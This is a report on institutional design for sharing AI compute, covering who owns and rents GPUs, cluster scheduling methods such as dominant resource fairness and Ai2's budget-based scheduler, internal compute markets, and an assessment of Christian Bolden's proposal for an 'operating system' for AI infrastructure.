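# Institutional Design for Coordinating Shared AI Compute Infrastructure

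## What AI compute is, who controls it and what a coordinating body would decide

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from AI processors, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), made mainly by the American company Nvidia, but there are rival designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies, universities and governments want these chips, but only a few organisations own them in large numbers, so most users work on machines that belong to somebody else. Cloud companies and national supercomputing centres decide who gets time on their machines. Governments and entrepreneurs have proposed bodies that would coordinate machines belonging to many owners.

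Compute is easier to ration than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and that one person's use of them leaves no less for others. Processors are physical objects, so their owners can count them, measure their work and shut people out of them. Processor time given to one user is also unavailable to everyone else.

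### Clusters, training and inference

A cluster is a set of processors on a fast network that can work together on one job, a piece of work that a user submits. Operators usually keep a cluster in one place because sending data over long distances slows the work. One of the largest is at a site in Abilene, Texas, that serves the AI developer OpenAI. By December 2025 the site was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity.

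Developers use clusters for training and inference. In training, the processors go through a vast body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. In inference, the finished model answers requests. An operator can load many copies of a finished model, each on a small group of processors, and spread them over several buildings or countries. Training a model takes more compute than any other single task, but inference for a popular product also takes a lot in total. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research (including training).

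A large training run needs thousands of processors to finish in a practical amount of time. Suppose the run takes 10^25 operations and each processor performs 4 × 10^14 a second, roughly what an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, sustains in practice. One processor would need 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years. Ten thousand processors would need about 29 days if coordinating them took no extra time.

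The processors also have to work at the same time. Each handles a slice of the data or of the model, and they combine their results at every step before starting the next. If one drops out, the others may sit idle until the operator replaces it and restarts the job from a checkpoint, a saved state of the work. So 300 free processors at one site and 700 at another are usually worth much less to a developer than 1,000 in one place, which makes compute harder to share out than money or electricity.

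### Who owns compute and who uses it

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore uses the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work, so the totals are rough.

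Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million were running by then if the delay between sale and operation is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held around a quarter. The count misses some owners, including buyers of smuggled chips, and credits technology companies with machines that outside investors may partly own.

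Ownership of AI compute doesn't reliably show who uses it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they run on. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
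| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the 16 million that may have been running. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose the advertisements and posts in people's feeds.

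Besides the hyperscalers, there are smaller clouds, often called neoclouds, that specialise in renting out AI processors. CoreWeave is a prominent one. Their share of the wider cloud market is still small. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026, when customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure for AI and other uses. Amazon took 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and CoreWeave 2%. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, took 3%, and Anthropic took 2%, so the line between AI developers and cloud providers is blurring.

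The size of public centres is harder to estimate because Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't list them separately. Regional shares of all AI compute, public and private, hint at how far behind some governments are. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 below 5% and that of the United States at around 75%. The EU's plan to support very large clusters, called AI gigafactories, had drawn 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but a year later nobody had begun to build one.

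Several of the largest providers compete with the customers they serve. Google rents processors to outside developers through Google Cloud and builds its own models at Google DeepMind. *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company allocates compute to DeepMind's research and model development before planning for its other businesses, which reduces short-term cloud revenue somewhat. He did not say how much capacity this takes from customers or how many customers it affects. SpaceX also trains its own models, but it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

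Ramzanali, a technology policy director at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* that providers in this position can choose which of the businesses that depend on them succeed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also significant investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is one of the largest investors in OpenAI. Ramzanali wants Congress to separate the cloud businesses from their parent companies, or at least to require them to serve all customers on reasonable terms and treat them equally. Google's stated policy would be hard to reconcile with a duty of equal treatment. The policy is weaker evidence that a provider favours some outside customers over others, and the rents that Google and SpaceX collect from a direct rival suggest that providers often put revenue ahead of rivalry.

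### Shortages of chips, electricity and access

The compute shortage has at least three parts, though people in the industry speak of it as a single shortage. A coordinating body could do much more about one part than about the others.

Chips and their components are scarce because factories cannot quickly make more. Sastry and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a handful of firms dominate key steps and output responds slowly to demand. In July 2026 Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year to $220 billion, with $20 billion of that due to more expensive data-centre components, including memory. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q2 Earnings* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said even this would leave the company short of capacity in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027. Jassy has reason to emphasize demand when addressing investors, but Pichai's account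 agrees with his. Pichai said that the compute Google has today reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that companies across the industry wished they had planned for twice as much.

A data centre cannot start operating until it has electricity, and new sites must wait for permits and a grid connection. The world's AI chips together need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues of a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay cost the owner $543 million, while a doubling of the electricity price cost $441 million. The model measures investors' returns rather than missing capacity, and the researchers call their conclusions tentative. Still, the comparison suggests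 that waiting for a grid connection constrains such a company more than the price of electricity does.

Buyers can struggle to get compute even where chips and power are in place. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Amazon had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and part of 2028. The company says it reserves some machines for customers without long contracts. Engineers who discussed the remarks reported trouble renting even ordinary machines that way, which is anecdotal evidence but comes from buyers. Pichai said new customers would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity for 2027. A university department with a one-year grant cannot sign for years ahead as a large developer can, and the rise in rental prices during 2026 affects it more.

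This part of the shortage may well grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The illustration extrapolates recent growth rates, which may not last, but it shows how quickly the share left for everyone else could shrink.

A coordinating body can change who may use the machines already running, on what terms, and whether other users get the hours an owner leaves idle. It cannot produce chips or substations in the week a user needs them. When every machine is busy, it can only move the shortage from one user to another, so its value depends entirely on how well it decides who gets access.

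### Allocation, mediation and enforcement

A university, a start-up and a government agency might all want the same 1,000 processors for the same week. The processors can provide 168,000 processor-hours that week, but the three requests total 504,000. The university wants to train a climate model. The start-up has to finish a product before its money runs out. The agency plans to analyse hospital records, which the law forbids it to expose to outsiders.

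Allocation means deciding who gets how much compute, and when. An equal split of 333 processors each might be useless, even though it looks fair, because the start-up's model may not fit on a third of the machines. Taking turns may work better. The agency could use all the machines on Monday and Tuesday, the start-up for the rest of the week, and the university the week after.

Mediation means settling conflicts between users whose claims cannot all be met. Suppose a start-up's job is still running on Sunday night with six hours left, and a university says its grant promised it this week. Somebody has to hear both sides and decide whether to preempt the job (stop it and free the processors) and who bears the loss of computing time. A rule written in advance settles some of these disputes, but others depend on facts that nobody foresaw. Users will accept the outcome of those more readily if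 they agreed beforehand on who would judge.

Enforcement means detecting breaches of the rules and acting on them. The operator has to keep other users away from the hospital records while the agency works, and erase them completely before the start-up begins. If the start-up borrows the university's account to keep running after its slot ends, the operator needs records that reveal this and the authority to cut the start-up off. Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" and "enforcement" more broadly, to describe what governments can do with compute. They use allocation to mean influencing which AI systems get built, when and by whom, and enforcement to mean securing compliance with AI rules in general.

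Inside one organisation, a single manager can do all of this, much as an operating system does for the programs on one computer. But when the 1,000 processors belong to several owners, a coordinator has only the powers that the owners have agreed to or that the law imposes on them. It may find a breach on a machine it has no right to switch off, or award time that an owner would rather sell elsewhere.

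### Five ways to share

A body that allocates compute needs a way to rank claims, and most rules combine a few basic methods. Pricing gives the machines to whoever will pay most, which favours well-funded users and discourages waste. A queue serves people in the order they arrive, which favours those who can plan early and wait. A quota gives each user a fixed share, which makes access predictable but favours established members, who keep their share even in weeks when they hardly need it. Expert review, in which a panel ranks written proposals, favours scientific merit as the panel sees it and applicants with practice in writing proposals. Political priority lets a government put certain uses first, which favours public emergencies and people with access to ministers.

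In the example, the start-up would probably get the compute if it were allocated by price, the university if by expert review, and the agency if by political priority. Providers mix these methods. Amazon sells most of its capacity by contract and keeps a reserve for customers who come later. Google, as owner, puts its own laboratory ahead of paying customers.

Arrangements for sharing compute range from the scheduler inside one organisation's cluster, the software that decides which job runs where and when, to proposals for an international facility. Five questions make it possible to compare them:

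1. Who owns the machines?
2. Who decides how they are used?
3. What does the arrangement share out, and by what rule?
4. How do the parties settle conflicts?
5. What happens to those who break the rules?

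## How one organisation divides its own cluster

An organisation that controls a whole cluster can decide which of its teams gets what. Managers set the rules, and a scheduler applies them to each job as it arrives. Two widely used systems for this are Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing and manages programs spread over many machines. Almost any rule works when there are spare processors. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008) point out in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* that once demand exceeds supply, the organisation needs a policy for choosing whose needs to meet, and keeping the machines busy is no longer the goal.

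### What the scheduler does

Suppose four teams share 1,024 processors and each has a quota of 256. A researcher on one team requests 64 processors for a two-day job. The scheduler puts the job in a queue, typically sorted by the priority managers have assigned and then by arrival time. When the job reaches the front, the scheduler checks the team's quota. If the team is already using 224 processors, another 64 would put it 32 over, so the job has to wait or run on capacity that another team isn't using.

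To place the job, the scheduler then looks for 64 free processors with enough memory, preferably close together on the network. If it finds too few, it either leaves the job in the queue or preempts a less important one. When the job ends, the scheduler frees the processors and charges the hours to the team's account.

A rigid quota wastes capacity whenever a team has little to run. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, lends out that capacity. Each team has a reserved quota, and jobs in a shared queue can use any GPUs the teams leave idle. The scheduler preempts those jobs when the quota's holder wants its GPUs back, so teams can count on their own quota but may lose borrowed GPUs at any moment. Runway reports that GPU utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points.

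If the scheduler doesn't account for past use when allocating borrowed capacity, a team with a steady stream of small jobs can take every processor as it comes free, while another team's single large job waits indefinitely for enough of them at once. This can happen even if the two teams have identical priorities and quotas. Nvidia addresses this with a scheduler that keeps a record of past use. Teams that have recently used a lot move down the order for borrowed capacity and teams that have waited move up, so their shares even out over days or weeks. The guaranteed quotas don't change.

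### Dominant resource fairness

Max-min fairness is a standard rule for dividing a single resource. Each of n users is entitled to 1/n of the resource, and if one wants less, the others split the unused part. With three users, one of whom wants only 20%, the other two get 40% each. Nobody does worse than under an equal split, and nobody gains by asking for more than they need.

But computing jobs need several resources at once, in different proportions. One user's tasks may fill the memory while barely using the CPUs (general-purpose processors), and another's may do the reverse. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (DRF), a 2011 paper by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, extended max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant resource is the resource for which their fraction of the cluster's total is largest, and that fraction is their dominant share. DRF applies max-min fairness to the dominant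 shares, keeping them equal as they rise until some resource runs out.

Their example is a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is CPU. A scheduler can carry out the rule one task at a time by always serving the user with the smaller dominant share. If A goes first, it proceeds like this:

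| Step | Task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 22% | 0% | 8 | 14 GB |
| 2 | B | 22% | 33% | 5 | 13 GB |
| 3 | A | 44% | 33% | 4 | 9 GB |
| 4 | B | 44% | 67% | 1 | 8 GB |
| 5 | A | 67% | 67% | 0 | 4 GB |

A ends up with three tasks and B with two, and each holds two thirds of the resource it uses most.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, reduce the rule to one formula. Divide each user's demands by that user's largest demand, with everything measured as a fraction of the cluster. A's demands become 1/2 for CPU and 1 for memory, and B's become 1 and 1/6. Call these numbers dᵢᵣ for user i and resource r. Every user's dominant share is then

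x = 1 / maxᵣ Σᵢ dᵢᵣ

The demands add up to 3/2 for CPU and 7/6 for memory. CPU has the larger sum, so it runs out first, and x = 1/(3/2) = 2/3.

Ghodsi and colleagues proved that DRF has four properties that people generally want from a fair division, and the example is small enough to check each of them:

- Sharing incentive: nobody does worse than with an equal slice of the cluster. Half of everything is 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB, on which A could run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5. DRF gives them 3 and 2.
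- Strategy-proofness: nobody gains by lying about what they need. If B pretends that each task needs 2 GB, its dominant resource is still CPU and it still gets two tasks.
- Envy-freeness: nobody would rather have another user's allocation. With B's 6 CPUs and 2 GB, A could run half a task. With A's 3 CPUs and 12 GB, B could run one.
- Pareto efficiency: nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. All nine CPUs are in use, so another task for A would have to take a CPU from B.

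Strategy-proofness matters in practice because users do cheat. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to anyone who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Users added loops to their programs just to keep the processors running.

In a cluster with m kinds of resource, DRF can deliver as little as roughly 1/m of the best possible total, on one natural measure of users' combined benefit. Parkes and colleagues showed that any rule that guarantees even one of sharing incentive, envy-freeness and strategy-proofness can do as badly. A laboratory that cares only about its combined results might reasonably give up some fairness for a higher total.

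### Why AI training strains these rules

On an AI cluster, GPUs are usually every user's dominant resource, so DRF usually amounts to dividing the GPUs equally. It is harder to decide when a job gets its GPUs, where they are located and how long it keeps them. Mahajan, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) found in *THEMIS* that established scheduling methods suit machine learning poorly because its jobs run for a long time, need their GPUs simultaneously and slow down when those GPUs are badly placed.

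Gusev (2026), in *The scheduler that starts 7 of your 8 GPU pods*, describes a training job that needs eight pods, the units in which Kubernetes starts programs, with one GPU each. Seven start within seconds, but there is no room for the eighth. The seven then hang at the first step where all eight have to combine their results, and they occupy their GPUs until somebody notices. This happens without any component failing, because the built-in scheduler treats every pod as a separate decision (CNCF, *Gang scheduling and topology-aware placement for AI training in Kubernetes*, 2026). Gang scheduling prevents this by starting all of a job's pods or none.

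All-or-nothing jobs also undermine DRF's guarantees, which assume that half the resources do half the work. Parkes and colleagues proved that when a task needs its full bundle of resources to run at all, no rule can combine strategy-proofness, Pareto efficiency and the sharing incentive. They designed a rule that keeps Pareto efficiency, the sharing incentive and a weakened form of envy-freeness, but users can gain by lying about their needs. So an organisation that runs large training jobs on its cluster has to either tolerate some waste or find another way to keep users honest.

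Teams with equal GPU quotas can get different amounts of work done, depending on where their GPUs sit in the network. The cloud company Fluidstack measured a 256-GPU job in three placements. Each training step took 412 milliseconds when all the GPUs were in one well-connected group, 631 when the job used whichever GPUs were free, and 905 when it was split between groups in the worst way. Throughput in the second and third cases was 65% and 46% of the best, so 256 GPUs in the worst placement do about as much work as 118 in the best. In newer machines that join 72 GPUs in one rack by very fast links, it matters most whether a job stays within the rack. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* cites a 43% loss of performance when the same job runs over the slower network instead. Both companies sell services that benefit from concern about placement, but nobody disputes that the slowest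 link holds up every processor in the job.

Teams with equal quotas may also have unequal chips, because operators buy new generations before the old ones wear out. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes large, mixed GPU fleets at the Chinese company Alibaba.

The length of training runs also makes processors harder to share. A laptop's operating system switches between programs many times a second, so each seems to run continuously and none waits long. A training run, by contrast, can occupy its processors for weeks, and stopping it wastes processor time. Suppose one of the four teams now wants to train a model on all 1,024 processors for a week. It can clear its own 256, but the other 768 are running other teams' jobs, which save a checkpoint every hour. If the scheduler stops those jobs without warning, each loses the work done since its last checkpoint,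 half an hour's worth on average. The total loss averages 768 × 0.5 = 384 processor-hours and could reach nearly 768, before counting the time to restart.

Preemption wastes less processor time when jobs get a warning. In *Introducing preemptible compute*, Together AI, a cloud company that sells preemptible processors at half its normal on-demand price, promises customers five minutes to wind down. If the three teams could all save their work in five minutes, they would lose at most 64 processor-hours. Waiting for their jobs to finish would waste far more. Suppose the jobs would finish at an even rate over the next 24 hours and the scheduler held each processor idle until the last one came free. Processors would sit idle for an average of 12 hours, and the cluster would waste 9,216 processor-hours unless the scheduler could fill the gaps with short jobs.

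Lost work is a smaller problem than the processor time the big run takes up. A week on 1,024 processors uses 172,032 processor-hours, which is exactly four weeks of the team's quota. The other three teams get nothing in that week. If they then have the whole cluster to themselves for three weeks, with about 341 processors each, all four teams end the month even. A rule that compares shares at each instant would never allow the big run, while one that compares them over a month would, but only if the first team stays off the cluster for the remaining three weeks.

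### Measuring fairness over time

Researchers responded by changing what schedulers try to equalise. Mahajan and colleagues proposed finish-time fairness, which compares how long a workload takes on the shared cluster with how long it would take on a private slice, defined as 1/N of the cluster when N workloads compete. A job that would take ten days on a private quarter of the cluster but takes twelve on the shared cluster has a ratio of 1.2. The aim is to keep every ratio at or below 1, so that no team would finish sooner on its own slice. This applies DRF's sharing incentive to completion time. Bad placement and long waits for a full set of processors both raise the ratio, so both now count as unfairness.

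The Themis scheduler hands out GPUs by auction, although no money changes hands. When GPUs come free, a central arbiter offers them to workloads, which bid by reporting how far particular GPUs would improve their fairness ratios. The arbiter accepts some short-term unfairness to place jobs efficiently and corrects it over a longer period. In a test based on job records from a real cluster, Themis improved fairness by a factor of more than 2.25 and ran the cluster about 5% to 250% more efficiently than leading schedulers of the time. The gain clearly depends heavily on the workload and the scheduler used for comparison. The method also needs a forecast of when each job will finish, but researchers often stop a run early or extend it once they see the results.

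Gandiva-fair, from Microsoft Research, shares GPU time across a whole cluster, even when its chips come from several generations. Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues describe it as the first scheduler to divide cluster-wide GPU time fairly among active users. It also lets users gain by trading. Suppose a new chip runs one team's job 1.2 times as fast as an old chip does, and a second team's job four times as fast. If the first team gives the second a new chip in exchange for two old ones, both get more work done.

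Many modern training jobs are also elastic, meaning they can change how many processors they use while running. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that each additional GPU speeds up a job by less than the one before. A scheduler can therefore take processors from a large elastic job and use them more productively elsewhere. In the four-team example, the big run could start on 512 processors, if its model fits on them, and expand as other runs finish.

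Google Cloud has software that lets reinforcement learning jobs take turns on the same chips. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the outcomes. Some processors generate attempts while others wait to update the model's weights, and then the first group waits while the second does the update. *Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the software saves a paused job's state and lets a second job use the chips until the first is ready. In early benchmarks, the share of time the chips were busy rose from about 40% to 70%, with no effect on the models' accuracy. This works because reinforcement learning jobs pause regularly as a normal part of their work, which conventional training runs don't.

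### The Allen Institute's scheduler

Better algorithms don't give a scheduler information about which work matters. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, ran into this problem and changed its system in 2026. It has thousands of Nvidia GPUs, in clusters of 88 to 1,024, and about 150 researchers who at any moment want two to three times as many GPUs as it has. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, which its infrastructure team published in October 2026, gives a frank account of what went wrong.

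The old scheduler ranked jobs by priority, and researchers could mark a job as protected from preemption. Each team had a limit on the number of GPUs that its protected jobs could hold at once, but no limit on how long they held them. Because users couldn't start a debugging job quickly, some ran empty jobs to hold GPUs for later. Users gave up nothing by choosing high priority, so eventually only high-priority jobs got GPU time. When a machine needed repair, engineers had to negotiate with the owners of the protected jobs on it, and this took up most of the time they spent answering support tickets.

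Ai2 first tried tighter control over priorities, and then gave important projects their own GPUs. That left machines idle, since teams are ready to train at different times of the year. The infrastructure team concluded that it had been wrong to ask managers to forecast how much compute a research project would need. Next month's needs depend on experiments nobody has run yet, but managers can say in advance how much one line of research matters compared with another.

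The institute now budgets GPU time in percentages. Leaders divide the total among programmes, and each programme's managers divide its part among projects. A programme with 70% of the total that gives half of it to one project guarantees that project 35%, however many jobs other teams submit. The scheduler uses these percentages to order the queue. It cannot preempt a job that draws on a budget until the job has run for a minimum time. Jobs without a budget can use idle GPUs, but the scheduler can preempt them at any time. A researcher who reserves GPUs with an empty job now wastes their own team's budget.

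Park's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean account of the project, gives the results of a 30-day trial. Teams received 98% of the GPU time they were due, and the worst served of 15 allocations received 90%. Nine out of ten debugging jobs started within 30 seconds, compared with two hours previously. Repairs that needed a person fell by 74%, because jobs now leave a faulty machine once their minimum time is up. But interactive sessions became somewhat less convenient, since their protection now ends after eight hours at most, and large jobs still waited a long time for enough free processors in one place.

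Ai2 defines occupancy as the fraction of available time assigned to a job. It was 98% both before and after the change, but the old figure counted parked jobs as occupied, so the comparison doesn't show how much more useful work the clusters now do. The trial was also short, and the team that built the system measured the results. The trial is good evidence that the scheduler delivers what managers decide, but it doesn't show whether they fund the right research. A team that can no longer cheat the scheduler also has more reason to lobby managers for a bigger budget.

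### Quotas and internal auctions

Ai2's budgets look a bit like money, and an organisation could go further by letting its teams bid for processors. The price a team offers can show how urgently it needs them this week, which a quota doesn't. Prices also give teams whose work can wait a reason to wait. If the four teams received equal budgets of tokens each week, the one planning the big run could save up for a month and choose a holiday week, when the price would be low.

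Ghodsi and colleagues compared DRF with a market of this sort, in which each user starts with an equal part of every resource and then trades. In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, trading uses the 4 GB that DRF leaves idle. But the outcome is less equal than under DRF, with dominant shares of 91% for A and 55% for B. The market is also easier to cheat than DRF. If B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, its share rises to 60%.

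In 2009, Google engineers Murray Stokely, Jim Winget and colleagues described a large-scale experiment with an internal market, in which teams bid for long-term quotas of processors, memory and storage in the company's clusters around the world. A simulated auction found prices at which demand matched supply, starting from reserve prices that were higher in busier clusters. In early results, teams moved from crowded clusters to quieter ones, though some paid large premiums to stay because adapting their software to another cluster would have cost them more. Managers setting quotas could hardly have learned this by asking, since every team would have called its location essential. The auction covered only long-term quotas, and ordinary scheduling handled the minute-by-minute decisions.

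Few organisations have adopted anything similar. In 2005 Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that researchers had revived the idea of computing markets every few years, but it had never caught on. They thought markets could work if designers solved the problems of fitting them to real computer systems. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two auction systems the same group built, one to schedule PlanetLab, a network of research machines at many sites, and the other to schedule a large testbed of sensors. The alternatives were a conventional queue with long delays, or an equal split of each machine that left everyone with too little when demand was high.

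AI training makes bidding harder in some ways. A team has to estimate the value of an experiment whose result it doesn't know, and pay for a run whose length it can only guess. If the price doubles in the third week of a four-week run, the team must find more tokens or stop with the model unfinished. Long leases at a fixed price would avoid this, but they would be as rigid as quotas. Inside an organisation, somebody also has to issue the tokens. A manager who decides how many each team gets is making the same judgement as a manager at Ai2 who sets a percentage. An auction is most useful where teams can shift their work between times or places, as Google's could. For a laboratory with one crowded cluster, a budget that accounts for past use achieves much of what an auction would, with less effort.

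### What a single owner can do

All these methods rely on somebody with authority over both the machines and the people who use them. At Ai2, managers set the shares and the scheduler applies them. When two teams need the whole cluster in the same week, a director who oversees both can choose between them and compensate the other team later with processors or something else, such as staff. Google's chief executive used the same authority to put DeepMind's needs ahead of those of the company's other businesses.

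Enforcement is simple for the same reason. The organisation runs the accounts and keeps the usage records, so it can see who is holding capacity with empty jobs and either stop the jobs or charge the team for them. If the abuse continues, it can cut the team's budget or discipline the person responsible.

Runway's *Borrowing the Night* describes how the company lends GPUs to its researchers when fewer customers are using its products. Research and customer traffic run on separate clusters, and even within one company, moving a machine between them takes 20 to 60 minutes. Runway therefore follows a timetable of a few broad periods instead of reacting to every dip in traffic. But it can take the machines back without the researchers' agreement. Between separate organisations, the lender's ability to reclaim machines depends on what the two agreed beforehand.

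## The proposal to give AI infrastructure an institutional operating system

A laboratory with its own cluster has managers who set priorities, a scheduler that applies them and the authority to stop people who cheat. In *AI's Dirty Secret* (*Cornell Policy Review*, 2026), Christian Bolden argues that the AI industry needs something similar. He says that the AI economy has no operating system, and that the United States regulates AI as software but builds it as infrastructure, through institutions that nobody coordinates. Bolden has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, because he runs a consultancy that advises governments, data-centre developers and investors on large projects.

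### Bolden's argument

An operating system is software that controls a machine's hardware, shares it among programs and keeps those programs apart. Bolden notes that even the best GPU cluster would crash without one. He says a company that wants to build a data centre has to negotiate separately with landowners, utilities, state regulators and county officials. Each company also fears that a rival will secure power and water first, so it ties them up early, although everyone might do better under a common plan.

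The proposal matches each of six operating system functions to an institution. This report adds the last column of the table, which gives the nearest equivalent in processor sharing.

| Function | Bolden's equivalent | His complaint | Equivalent in sharing processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Permits and queues for grid connection | Officials take projects in order of arrival, whatever their importance | The queue for processor time |
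| Memory allocation | Grid capacity | Developers treat the grid as limitless | Finding enough processors and memory for a model |
| Interrupt handling | Public opposition and lawsuits | Nobody deals with objections early, so they stall projects indefinitely | Preempting a job |
| Security | Supply chains and hardware integrity | The industry lacks basic standards for verifying hardware | Keeping users' data and models apart |
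| Device management | Local governments and zoning | Developers face thousands of separate boards | Running the same job on different chips |
| Resource allocation | Electricity and water markets | Companies outbid public utilities, and residents bear the cost | Prices, quotas or budgets |

Bolden writes almost entirely about power, water, land and permits. If his system worked perfectly, the country would have more clusters, but the system would not determine which universities or start-ups get to use them.

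His comparison to device drivers works better than his comparison of lawsuits to interrupts. A device driver translates standard commands into the ones a particular printer or disk uses, and a standard application form that every county accepted would do a similar job. When a device interrupts a processor, the operating system pauses the running program, handles the signal and then resumes the program. But a resident who sues over a depleted well may want to stop the project permanently, and a court may agree.

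Bolden calls the underlying problem institutional latency. He argues that technical capability grows exponentially while the capacity of public bodies to assess and permit projects grows only linearly, and the latency is the widening gap between them. He calls the gap quantifiable but offers no unit or estimate. One possible measure is the number of months between a developer's application and its grid connection. He also proposes that investors account for deployment risk, the probability that they can't turn money into a working data centre because institutions fail to keep up.

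His remedy has three parts. The first is nested authority, which places local decisions inside regional and national frameworks. The second is a move to cooling systems that recycle their water, with nearby greenhouses or heating networks using the waste heat. The third is a fund for local utilities that developers would pay into, so that host communities share in the gains.

Bolden supports the proposal with historical examples. Railways had property rights and rail law, electricity had public utility commissions, and the internet had shared protocols and a body to coordinate its addresses. In his table of these earlier "operating systems", the entry for AI is "vacuum". But he insists that an operating system is an active arbiter that works in real time, not a passive set of guidelines. Property law is much closer to a set of guidelines. His examples support the modest claim that new industries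 need new rules and institutions, but give little support to the idea of a central arbiter.

### How computer scientists use the comparison

Researchers published several comparisons between operating systems and AI systems in 2026. They wrote about software agents (AI programs that plan and carry out tasks), not about how public institutions should share data centres or power. But they defined their terms more carefully than Bolden did, so their work is useful for testing his.

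In *The Three-Ring Architecture*, Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández (2026) make the strongest claim. They argue that a software layer for a company's agents would be an operating system in function, not just by metaphor, if it did four things: hide differences between pieces of hardware, coordinate programs, enforce permissions and give developers a stable platform. Applications cannot bypass an operating system's permissions, and a company could plausibly make its layer's permissions equally binding because one management controls all its systems and can force every agent through the layer. Both researchers work for SciTheWorld, which developed the approach, and their evidence comes from the company's own deployments.

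Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, are more cautious. They compare a language model to a processor, the text it can consider at once to main memory, and the software that runs agents to an operating system. They try to identify where the comparison fails, and warn that "resembles" does not imply "is". They say a mapping that remains rhetorical may inspire people but won't produce testable predictions or usable design principles. They find that earlier researchers disagreed about whether the model corresponds to the processor or to the operating system.

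Bolden's mapping has the same weakness. It lists electricity twice, as memory and as a resource for sale. It also treats permits as a form of scheduling, but schedulers can rank by date, price or public benefit, so a planner still doesn't know which to use for projects.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) is the closest technical parallel to his problem because it doesn't assume that one organisation owns the whole system. The design governs what agents may do and on whose authority, but it is still a proposal without performance results. An agent can pass authority to another agent, but never more than it has, and the system records each transfer. The design does not include Linux, Windows or the hardware. Because there is no single owner, it relies on whoever already controls each machine to carry out decisions, and a compute coordinator would have to do much the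 same.

### Testing the analogy property by property

The hardware gives an operating system exclusive control of the machine. A processor has a privileged mode that only the core of the operating system can use, so every other program must request memory, files or network access from that core. The operating system also observes every request, can interrupt any program, measures resources in common units and doesn't need anyone's consent. An institution that spans many owners starts with none of these advantages and can acquire some more easily than others.

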